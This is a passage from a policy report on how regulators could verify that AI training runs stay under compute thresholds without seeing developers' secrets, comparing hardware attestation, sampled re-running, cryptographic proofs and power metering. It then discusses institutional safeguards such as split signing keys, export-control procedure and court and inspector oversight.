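If a regulator tested twenty volunteered models from below the threshold and found none dangerous, as many as 15% of the models there could still be dangerous. Sixty clean results would lower that limit to 5%. The real share could be higher, because volunteers are probably more careful than other developers. But the check would put no new duty on developers below the threshold, and finding a dangerous model would give the regulator evidence for lowering the threshold.

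## Choose a way to verify compliance without seeing the work

Once lawmakers set a threshold, somebody has to check who has crossed it. Officials could inspect the developer's records, but they would then see its code, data and plans. A better check would give the verifier (the party that checks) only one fact, such as "this run stayed below 10^26 FLOP". The prover (the party that has to show it kept the rule) would keep the rest secret.

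### How nuclear inspectors approached it

An inspector watching a country dismantle warheads wants to know whether a sealed container holds a weapon part. The country can't show the inspector the radiation readings, because they would reveal the weapon's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a solution called an information barrier. A detector inside a closed cabinet measures the container, and a computer in the same cabinet compares the readings with agreed values, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red light.

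Both sides have to trust the cabinet. The owner must be sure that no readings leak out of it, and the inspector must be sure that the light isn't wired to always show green. The usual remedy is a simple design that both sides examine. The system is a good model for the design, but it is weak evidence that rivals would accept one, because the two governments never put it into use.

A warhead sits in one place, whereas a training run takes months and thousands of chips, and leaves no object to measure. The two sides therefore have to agree on three things before they choose any technology:

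- **Which operations count.** Chips often do more arithmetic than the training method strictly needs, for example when they repeat work. A counter in the hardware would include the extra operations, and a developer's formula might not.
- **Where the run begins.** If a developer continues training an older model, the rule should say whether the older computing counts.
- **How many questions the verifier may ask.** One yes or no reveals little. But a verifier who could keep changing the limit and asking again would halve the range of possible answers each time, and after ten questions would know the developer's total to within a thousandth of the original range.

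Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the verifier also needs to know both that what the developer declared is true and that the developer did no large undeclared work. Most of the methods below are much better at checking one than the other.

### Begin with the bill

As the calculation for the EU's threshold showed, a customer's bill is sometimes enough to verify compliance. If the large US developer ran all its 2,000 H100s in Malaysia at peak speed for 180 days, they would do 3.1 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, or 6.2 × 10^25 on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. Both totals are under the 10^26 limit. The Malaysian provider can sign a statement that the developer couldn't have reached the limit on the provider's chips, without disclosing how many chips the developer used or in which months.

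But the provider can't tell whether the developer continued the run somewhere else, and for a bigger cluster the bill doesn't show whether the run stayed under the limit. Suppose the developer trains its next model on 30,000 of its own H100s for 90 days and declares 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is under the limit, but it is only 30% of what the chips could have done at peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is far over the limit.

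### A signed statement from the chip

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity or about what it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, and adds one thing to the signed reply in a location check, a fingerprint of the software:

1. When the protected area starts up, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint together with the verifier's random number, so that an old statement won't do.
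3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program both sides have approved.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software. The signature therefore shows which program is running, but not whether the program is a good one. If the approved program adds up a job's operations and releases only "below" or "not below", it acts as an information barrier. Both sides have to read the program first, the developer to check that it releases nothing more and the verifier to check that it counts correctly.

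Parts of such a verification system exist. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in which it tested AI safety confidentially on protected hardware. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) presents EVOLVE, a research system that produces evidence of each operation in an AI job running on a protected virtual machine. Ansari considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant hardware because its protected area is on the AI chip itself, but judges that attestation for regulators still needs research.

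One reason is scale, because a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the protected mode on AI chips didn't yet cover jobs that used several chips together, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Security is the bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the protected-computing and related security features of Intel and its rival AMD. Makers can't usually repair a flaw in the silicon after they sell the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Manufacturers designed these features mainly to protect a customer's data from a cloud provider. A verifier needs them to withstand a developer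 who owns the building, has months alone with the machines and may have a billion-dollar reason to misreport. Baker and colleagues expect that current chips would probably fail this much harder test.

### A separate processor that issues receipts

Petrie and colleagues would leave the AI chip unchanged and add a second, simpler processor, called a guarantee processor, between the chip and everything else. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in or out. Both sit in a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tries to open it, the enclosure wipes the secret keys, and the processor can no longer sign anything. The design would be open source so that any country could examine it.

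To check the 90-day run, the system could work as follows:

1. Each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and signs a receipt every day. With 30,000 chips and 90 days, that makes 2.7 million receipts.
2. Each receipt carries a serial number, so that a missing one shows up.
3. It also carries fingerprints of the model at the start and end of the day. Every day's starting fingerprint has to match the previous day's last one, and the first has to belong to an untrained model.
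4. The guarantee processors send each other their receipts in encrypted form, and one of them adds up the total.
5. The verifier gets a single signed statement that the model with this final fingerprint took fewer than 10^26 operations.

The serial numbers and fingerprints are one way to fill in the details, but Petrie and colleagues do describe the essential idea: the devices combine detailed claims into one vague claim without revealing the exact total. Of all the methods, this is the closest to the nuclear inspector's green light.

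It also exists mostly as a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Baker and colleagues analyse a related device, a network tap that records a sample of the traffic between chips. Tapping the links between servers means handling about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Links between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would require makers to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the machine. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

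People may be tempted to misuse a processor that can read everything. The scheme's privacy depends on what the guarantee processor's software may release, and Petrie and colleagues include an option for the same device to block forbidden jobs. A country that accepted the device for counting would have installed most of what a remote shut-off needs, so it matters who may change the rules in the chip.

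### Re-running a random sample

A verifier can catch a false account of a training run by repeating only part of it. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, together with the data it used in between. It gives the verifier a fingerprint of these records, so that it can't alter them later without being detected. The verifier then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the copy at the end.

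The verifier needs the model, data and code to do this, so the re-running has to happen in a sealed place, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and guards the chips so that the developer can't rig the result. The developer supervises the building and controls everything that leaves it so that the verifier can't take the model out. Baker and colleagues compare this to nuclear arms inspections, where representatives of the inspected country accompany the inspectors at all times.

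If a share p of the records is false and the verifier tests k of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The total number of records hardly matters, provided it is much larger than k. Suppose the developer divides the 90-day run into 10,000 intervals of about 13 minutes. If 5% were false, testing 59 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. Those 59 intervals take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which a sealed cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish in 16 days at 30% of peak speed. But the developer would have to store 10,000 copies of the model, or 20 petabytes at two terabytes per copy, roughly the size of a trillion-parameter model.

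Repeating the same training rarely gives exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which can vary. The verifier must therefore accept small differences without accepting false records. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model at each step, and uses experiments to set how much they may differ. Baker and colleagues say it is still unclear which additional checks would be enough to rule out convincing fakes.

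### When the re-run matches every bit

Running a finished model is more predictable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Naci Cankaya of MIRI ran unmodified AI software on several types of Nvidia chip and found that the rounding was not random. The same inputs and set-up gave results identical to the last bit, except with models compressed in certain ways. He traced those exceptions to software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

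A provider who wants its work to be repeatable has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how it divided the work among chips
- the versions of the software
- how many requests the chips handled together at each step

The last is one extra number per step, so the recording adds almost no overhead. Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. He compared its results for one of the main building blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a real chip's results on a text of 4,000 tokens, and found no differences among 71 million intermediate values.

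The verifier therefore doesn't need Nvidia chips or many machines. If a provider misreported 0.1% of its answers, checking 3,200 samples would expose this with 96% probability. Cankaya estimates that the checking would take tens to hundreds of processors, however busy the provider was.

This is the strongest of the experiments, because the verifier checks for a simple match instead of judging what is close enough. But it doesn't cover training, where numbers are more often added in an unpredictable order, so it can't show how much computing power was used to train a model. It would suit a rule about how models are used, such as a requirement that a company serve the same model it submitted for safety tests. The verifier also needs the exact weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret, so the re-run should happen in a sealed cluster.

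### Sampled cryptographic proofs

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, let a customer check an answer without repeating the whole calculation. A neural network works in layers, and each value in a layer depends on values in the one before. The check goes backwards through them:

1. The provider computes the answer and commits itself to every intermediate value by publishing a fingerprint of them all.
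2. The customer picks one of the output values at random. The provider reveals it, along with the values that fed into it.
3. The customer recalculates the output value using the weights of the model it asked for.
4. The customer picks one of the values that fed into it and does the same again, layer by layer, back to the original question.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking values at random points in the network, but found that two models often differ noticeably only in the later layers. A path from the answer back to the question has to pass through those layers.

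In tests on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a language model, the method cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. It also detected every case in which the provider used a model that behaved very differently from the promised one.

The method is fast because it doesn't check every step, so its guarantee is statistical. Its resistance to a determined cheat is a conjecture that several experiments support. The method also reveals some of the values it checks, which gives away some information about the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to hide these values, but they would slow the method somewhat. Like Cankaya's method, it checks answers, so it wouldn't help with the 10^26 limit.

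### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, without revealing anything else. To prove that it ran a calculation correctly, the prover writes the calculation as a long list of equations, commits to all the values in them, and answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false.

One standard technique for checking quickly is the sumcheck protocol. Most of a neural network's computation consists of adding up products. If a sum has 2^n terms, the verifier can check the total in n short rounds, each halving the remaining problem. A sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

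The prover still has to process all the terms, in a form of arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give the costs that different research teams have reported:

| What the proof covers | Size of model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | Just over 13 minutes |
| Writing text | 124 million to 270 million parameters | Up to 174 or 86 tokens a minute, depending on the model |
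| One step of light fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |

These times come from different machines with different settings, so we can't use them to rank the systems. But they show that proving a frontier training run is infeasible. If the ratio of 1,000 held for the developer's 90-day run, its 30,000 chips would need about 246 years to produce the proof. Memory is also a problem, since proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes in total.

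Claims of faster proofs need caution. The company Attestable says it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on a single H100. Xia and colleagues note that the figure comes from the company's blog and hasn't been peer reviewed. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by 12 August the company had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test and hadn't said which proof system it used. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none sold such proofs as a product.

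The technique takes much less computation if the guarantee processors sign their counts. Instead of proving the training itself, the developer then only has to prove that 2.7 million signed numbers add up to less than 10^26, which is a tiny calculation compared with training a model. The verifier would learn nothing about any individual chip or day. This protects the developer's secrets, but the hardware must still be trustworthy, because false counts would produce a false total.

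### What a power meter can rule out

Methods that check declared work don't show that the developer did nothing else. Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable might reveal extra work while showing very little about its content. Baker and colleagues included such sensors in their 2025 plan, and a year later Mauricio Baker worked with Kimpson and colleagues to measure how much the meter could prove.

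They found that energy is a poor guide to the number of operations. On Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, one operation used from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation can vary by a factor of two. The same energy reading could therefore come from fewer operations that each use more energy or from more operations that each use less.

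Kimpson and colleagues turned this into a limit on hidden work, β, as a share of everything the machine could do in the declared number format. The hidden work has to fit within the doubt about energy, and it also has to fit into the time the machine has left, so β is the smaller of two numbers:

β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and (γ × (1 − h))

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The term s, about 2.14, is the uncertainty in the declared work's energy divided by the energy of one hidden operation. The allowance for idle power and other overheads, b, is about 0.26. The term γ is how fast hidden work could run relative to declared work, and is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers. The worst case comes at h = 0.42, where both expressions give 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire capacity for 16-bit work.

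That is a theoretical limit, and no real job may reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of jobs that used the same energy, one honest and one with hidden work, and the hidden work came to as much as 0.41 of capacity. Extra information reduces the limit:

| What the verifier knows, each row adding to the last | Largest hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 |
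| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work is like one of two measured AI jobs | 0.071 |
| That the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

The 0.34 figure depends on the verifier also knowing how fast the chip's clock was running, which nobody can yet determine reliably from outside. Without the clock speed, re-running leaves the limit at about 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip that the meter can't confirm. All the measurements come from single chips of one model, read through the chip's own sensor, whereas a real inspector would read an outside meter for a whole building.

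### Proving the 90-day run stayed under the limit

The developer declared 7 × 10^25 FLOP, 3 × 10^25 below the limit. That gap is 0.13 of the 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP its chips could have done. To be sure that the developer stayed under the limit, the verifier must rule out hidden work larger than that. If the A100 figures held for H100s, a meter combined with re-running couldn't do so, because it only rules out hidden work above 0.34 of capacity. The verifier would also have to accept the assumption about the kind of hidden work, which lowers the threshold to 0.071.

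The margin below the limit matters as much as the technology. If the developer had declared 9.5 × 10^25, the verifier would have had to rule out anything above 0.02, which none of the power measurements achieves. A developer who wants a cheap and private check can make it easier by staying well below the limit.

With hardware that exists today, the developer and the verifier could combine several methods:

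1. They agree which operations count, that the developer starts from an untrained model, and that the verifier will ask only one question.
2. The developer hands over fingerprints of its saved models and records during the run, not afterwards.
3. The verifier picks 59 intervals at random and repeats them in the sealed cluster.
4. A meter records the energy of the whole cluster, and the developer's staff can report any undeclared work in confidence.
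5. A computer in the sealed cluster compares the results with the agreed limits, and the verifier learns "below", "not below" or "can't tell".

The third answer, "can't tell", matters because power measurement will often be inconclusive. A rule that treated it as guilt would punish honest developers whose runs came close to the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous signs in steps, starting by asking for clarification and then conducting a focused investigation.

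Guarantee processors would shorten the procedure to the receipts and one signed statement, and the developer wouldn't have to take its model to another building. But somebody would first have to build the processors, test them and install them with 30,000 chips.

### An unjust rule with perfect privacy

All of these methods protect the developer's data, but they can be used to enforce unfair rules. Suppose a government bans AI models that criticise it. A developer could load its secret model into a trusted execution environment, run the official test and send back a signed "pass". The government could then enforce its censorship without any code, weights or conversations leaking.

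Petrie and colleagues describe devices that could run such tests during training and refuse to continue if a model failed. They intend the tests to detect dangerous abilities, but the hardware would work equally well for political opinions. Privacy technology could even make a bad rule easier to pass, because protecting trade secrets might be companies' only reason to oppose it. An assessor should therefore judge the rule first, as if the verifier could see everything, and only then consider how much the technology would hide.

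A pass-or-fail result is also hard to dispute. If a fault causes a false fail, the developer may have to open its records to prove that it complied, which the system was meant to prevent. A neutral expert bound to secrecy could examine the evidence instead.

### The hardware maker still has to be honest

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the key inside the chip, which the manufacturer put there. If Nvidia or someone in its supply chain kept a copy, they could sign false statements. American officials may be comfortable with this, but a Chinese verifier checking an American developer would have to trust an American company. The developer worries instead that a backdoor in the protected area could expose its work.

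Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust, because anyone can check the mathematics. But they prove only that a stated calculation is correct, not that a developer declared all its chips. If a proof relies on signed counts, the verifier must also trust the hardware that produced them.

The two sides can reduce how much trust they need. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use identical devices of the simplest possible design, oversee the manufacture together, and take apart a random sample to compare with the published plans. This is much easier for a small sensor or guarantee processor than for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, which is a good reason to keep the verification hardware separate. Sealed clusters also help because the verifier can use chips it trusts, though it still has to trust whoever made them.

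### Which method to choose

The cheapest check that answers the question is usually also the most private. For a customer whose chips couldn't have reached the threshold, the bill is enough. For a large run, it makes sense to combine a check of the declared work with a check for hidden work, because the methods fail in different ways.

| Method | What the verifier learns | Whom one must trust | Slowdown | Readiness in December 2026 |
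|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement based on the bill | That the customer's rented chips couldn't have reached the limit | The cloud provider | None | Usable now |
| Attestation | Which approved program ran, and its answer | The chip maker, and whoever checked the program | Low | On sale, but not secure enough against a determined owner |
| Guarantee processor | One combined claim, such as "below 10^26" | The maker of the processor and enclosure | Should be low, but depends on the design | Design stage |
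| Re-running samples of training | Whether the sampled records are true | Both sides' guards at the sealed cluster, and the maker of its chips | Little for the developer, apart from storage | Needs a sealed cluster and better tests for faked records |
| Bit-exact re-running of inference | Whether the declared model gave the sampled answers | The same as for training samples | Almost none | Works in experiments on Nvidia chips |
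| Sampled cryptographic proofs | Whether the promised model gave an answer, and some of its internal values | Nobody in particular, but the security is partly a conjecture | Milliseconds an answer | Research prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Only that the stated calculation is correct | The mathematics and the software | About 1,000 times for fine-tuning | Small models only |
| Power measurement | Total energy, and a loose limit on hidden work | Whoever makes and guards the meter | None | Tested on single A100 chips, and weak alone |

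## Limit the people who hold the power

A device that keeps a developer's data private can still enforce an unfair rule, so it matters who writes the rule and who can change it. Engineers can limit those people's power by building chips that can't carry out certain orders, and lawmakers can limit it by requiring them to publish their reasons and answer to someone they can't dismiss. Neither is enough alone, because a court may hear a case months after the chips have stopped working, and a chip can't check whether a properly signed order is fair.

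### Rules that run on the chip

Officials can't misuse data they never receive. Suppose every exported chip could exchange data at full speed with at most 63 others. The university group could keep using its 64 chips, but nobody could easily join thousands of exported chips into a cluster for frontier training. The chips would send no reports, and officials would see no applications or customer lists.

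But such a rule can't make exceptions. The large US developer couldn't link its 2,000 chips, even though it has done nothing wrong. Anyone who could lift the limit for it would have the discretion that the designers wanted to remove. The limit will also go out of date as researchers learn to train models with less communication between chips, so the designers need a way to update it. Whoever controls the updates could turn a limit on cluster size into a ban on particular customers.

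If the maker publishes the chip's program, outsiders can look for hidden functions, and owners can use attestation to check that their chips run the published version. Chips could also accept an update only after the public has had 30 days to read it. Publication helps smugglers too, but they can buy a chip and take it apart anyway, and secrecy didn't protect the Clipper chip. Putting the rules in a separate guarantee processor would let chipmakers publish that processor's design without revealing trade secrets about the AI chip.

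### Five key-holders

Updates, chip licences and shut-off orders all depend on a signature. Cryptographers can split the signing key among five people so that any three can sign together but two can't. The whole key is never assembled.

Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and so willing to sign an abusive order. Separately, each has a 10% chance of refusing a proper order without cause. If an order needs k signatures out of n, and p is the chance that any one holder is corrupt, then

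chance of misuse = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. With three signatures out of five, this is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9%. Blocking a proper order takes n − k + 1 refusals. That is also three, so the chance of wrongful blocking is the same.

| Signatures required | Chance of misuse | Chance of wrongful blocking |
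|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best number of signatures depends on what they authorize. For an order to shut chips off, misuse is usually worse than failing to act, so requiring four signatures may be right even though the holders would fail to stop a dangerous run 8% of the time.

Renewing a chip licence is different, because a wrongful refusal to sign stops an honest owner's chips. If the Malaysian provider had to renew every month, and each holder's chance of refusing were independent from month to month, a three-signature rule would have about a 10% chance of blocking it at least once a year, and a five-signature rule would almost certainly do so. It would be safer to renew licences automatically for chips that had passed their latest location check, unless several holders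 signed a refusal. An official then couldn't shut down a critic by not signing.

### When one government appoints them all

The calculation assumes that one holder being corrupt doesn't make another more likely to be. Suppose instead that a government appoints some of the holders, who do what it wants, and that there is a 10% chance it wants something abusive. The other holders remain independent, and an order needs three signatures.

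| Keys the government controls | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 10% |

A government that controls three keys needs nobody else's signature. If it appoints all five holders, requiring every signature doesn't help either, and the risk is 10% instead of 0.001%. So no appointer should control enough keys to approve an order or to block one. Holders can also fail together for technical reasons, for example if they all keep their keys on the same model of device and someone finds a flaw in it.

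For exported chips, one key could go to the Commerce Department and one each to a judge's appointee, the importing country, an international body and a group of independent engineers. American officials would object that foreign holders might protect smugglers. If a shut-off required four of the five signatures, any two holders could block it, but an importing country such as Malaysia couldn't block it alone.

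Nuclear weapons pose the same dilemma, because a launch system must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew elsewhere must also agree. Nobody is known to have launched an American nuclear missile without authority, which is fairly good evidence that shared control can stop one rogue insider.

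The nuclear launch procedure is not designed to stop the president, who can order a launch alone. Launch officers check whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for launch duty, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Similarly, if five Commerce Department employees held keys and checked only that an order came from the Commerce Secretary, they would protect chip owners from thieves but not from the Secretary.

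### What the law can add

Laws can bind officials who never handle a key, and for now no official does. A law can state what officials may use a power for and limit what they may demand, so that an official who asked the Malaysian provider for its customers' code would have to show where the law allows it. A law can also require officials to publish draft rules and answer comments before the rules take effect, and to defend their decisions in court. Inspectors can read files that outsiders never see, and whistle-blowers, if the law protects them, can tell the inspectors which files to open. Public reports can reveal patterns that no single applicant would notice, such as a country whose applications never get an answer.

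Measured against these limits, the November 2026 rule does poorly on procedure and somewhat better on purpose.

| Limit | The November rule |
|---|---|
| Defined purposes | Officials gave reasons, but broad ones |
| Caps on demands | A fixed list for suppliers' monthly reports, but only "sufficient information" for checks on data centres |
| Notice and comment | In force two months before comments close |
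| Court review | Very narrow |
| Inspectors | None of its own, though the Commerce Department has an inspector general |
| Whistle-blower protection | General law for federal employees, which does little for a foreign data centre's staff |
| Public reports | An unclassified report to Congress, which may have a secret annex |

The reasons include preventing the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and disruption of the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That list is specific enough to rule out some misuse, such as punishing a country over a fishing dispute. But the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five that need licences after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This is a weaker check than requiring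 a second signature, because the Commerce Secretary only has to consult one of the others, and the president chose all three.

### Acting before the comments

BIS didn't have to wait for comments, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the general American laws on advance notice, public comment and court review (text on govinfo, the government's document service). The main exception is fines, for which a company can get a formal hearing.

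Administrations of both parties have used this freedom. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that chip rules under President Biden took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before their official publication. The AI Diffusion Rule also took effect before BIS had read any comments, but most of its requirements began four months later, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Morrison Foerster recalls that the delay gave industry and American allies time to protest before a new administration dropped the rule.

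The November rule allows less time. Importers in Malaysia needed a licence immediately, except for shipments already on their way, which had a 30-day allowance. Existing data centres with restricted customers have until 17 February, so BIS has 29 days after comments close to correct any mistake that affects them.

### The missing statute

BIS first advised in January 2009 that export rules didn't cover rented computing power, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies built their compliance systems on that advice.

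The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could license remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it does for exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). But it had not cleared the Senate by 17 November, the day after BIS released its rule, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

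WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. That inference is reasonable, though an agency may also want a clearer law just to avoid lawsuits. BIS also has an argument under existing law. The 2018 Act covers "in-country transfers", which include a change in what an item is used for within a foreign country, and BIS counts renting chips to restricted companies above the threshold as such a change.

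The argument is strong when a seller ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve those companies, because export law has long restricted sales for particular uses. It is weaker when an operator that has owned its chips for years signs a new customer, since nobody sells or moves anything. The 90-day deadline is also a problem because, as WilmerHale notes, BIS didn't identify which prohibition the new licences would lift, so a data centre may have to ask permission without knowing exactly what is forbidden.

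BIS also applies its new reading of the 2023 rule to the past. According to Holland & Knight, it asks sellers to report themselves if they supplied, without a licence, a data centre that rented mostly to a restricted company. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review ridicules the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. A seller that supplied such a data centre in 2024 must now either report a sale that the published advice seemed to allow or say nothing and risk a penalty. This is unfair to sellers who relied on that advice, whether or not Chinese companies should be able to rent the chips.

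A company would have few grounds for challenging the rule. The 2018 Act excludes ordinary review, so the company couldn't simply ask a judge to find the rule unreasonable. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that had challenged its place on BIS's trade blacklist. The court accepted that it could step in if BIS had clearly exceeded its legal powers, but it set a very demanding standard. The doubt about the missing statute therefore matters more than it would for most regulations, because apart from constitutional claims it may be the only argument a company has.

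Passing the Act would settle that doubt. It would also make BIS more powerful, so Congress should use the same vote to restore some court review and limit what BIS may ask data centres about their customers.

### Letters to single companies

BIS can also tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular items or customers, without changing the published rules. According to National Law Review, the November rule lets BIS do this when it sees an unacceptable risk that chips will go to a forbidden data centre. The government used such a notice in April 2025 to stop Nvidia selling the H20 to China.

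A letter from BIS can stop a suspicious shipment within a day, without warning the buyer's other suppliers. It can also leave two competitors under different rules, with neither able to see the other's letter. An official who wanted a favour from a company could threaten to send a letter, or offer to withdraw one, and the public might never know. BIS could reduce these risks and keep most of the benefit if each letter went to the Commerce Department's inspector general at the same time and lapsed after six months unless BIS put the restriction in a published rule.

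### Speed and secrecy

Defenders of these powers argue that advance notice helps the people a control aims to stop. If BIS had published the Malaysian licence requirement as a draft, smugglers would have had at least 60 days to import chips before it took effect, and nobody could have recalled those chips afterwards. Epoch's trade figures suggest more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia over two years, or about $250 million every 60 days. That would buy about 8,000 chips at $30,000 each, and smugglers would probably rush to buy more.

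This is a good defence of the import licence but a poor one of the control on renting. A provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, so delaying the rental control by a few months would have done much less harm. Advance notice would also have revealed little, because the House had debated the subject in January. BIS gave existing data centres another 90 days, which shows that it could wait. It could have brought in the import licence immediately and published the rental control as a draft.

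Decisions can be reviewed even when the reasons for them must stay secret. An official who explained publicly why she refused a buyer might reveal which employee was an informant, but a judge can read that evidence in private. Britain's courts sometimes let a security-cleared lawyer challenge secret evidence for someone who isn't allowed to see it. Rules can also be reviewed confidentially. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill, introduced by two senators in June 2026, that would set up committees of technical experts to review export controls, including those on chips and AI. Members would sign confidentiality agreements and serve for three years. They could catch technical mistakes before a rule took effect, but they would be poor judges of political abuse if the officials they advised also chose them.

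### Did similar safeguards hold?

Congress created a secret court in 1978 to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents, after investigators found that American agencies had spied on activists and politicians. Its judges usually hear only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 the government made roughly 34,000 requests, and the court rejected about a dozen. Rejections don't reflect all of the court's scrutiny, because it also makes the government change some requests before approving them. It reported doing so for about a quarter of requests over three months in 2013.

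The phone-records programme is better evidence. In 2006 the court secretly let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of nearly all Americans' calls. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order. Two years later an ordinary appeals court, which heard lawyers for both sides, ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, and the next month Congress voted to end it. The secret court did better at enforcing its own conditions. When the government admitted in 2009 that the NSA had been searching the records improperly, the court restricted the searches for months. So secret judges can supervise a programme fairly well, but are much less reliable at deciding whether it is legal when they hear only the government's side.

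Inspectors can catch errors that judges miss. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four applications. The inspector general's staff then checked 25 others against the FBI's files and found apparent errors in every one, though the department later judged nearly all of them minor. But inspectors are less independent when they can easily be fired. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

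Listed American companies have long had to publish accounts that an outside auditor has examined, but the company pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. If governments let data centres choose who certifies their identity checks, the certifiers would have the same conflict of interest.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Most of the employees who were publicly named lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Whistle-blowers also need someone who will act on their reports. The commission received six serious complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment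 business but failed to uncover his fraud before it collapsed in 2008.

Since 2010 the commission has paid whistle-blowers 10% to 30% of the large fines that result from their reports. Governments could reward people who report chip smugglers in the same way. But when an official reports that a colleague is delaying a critic's licence application, there is no fine to share. Congress would have to protect her job directly and let her complain to someone outside the Commerce Department.
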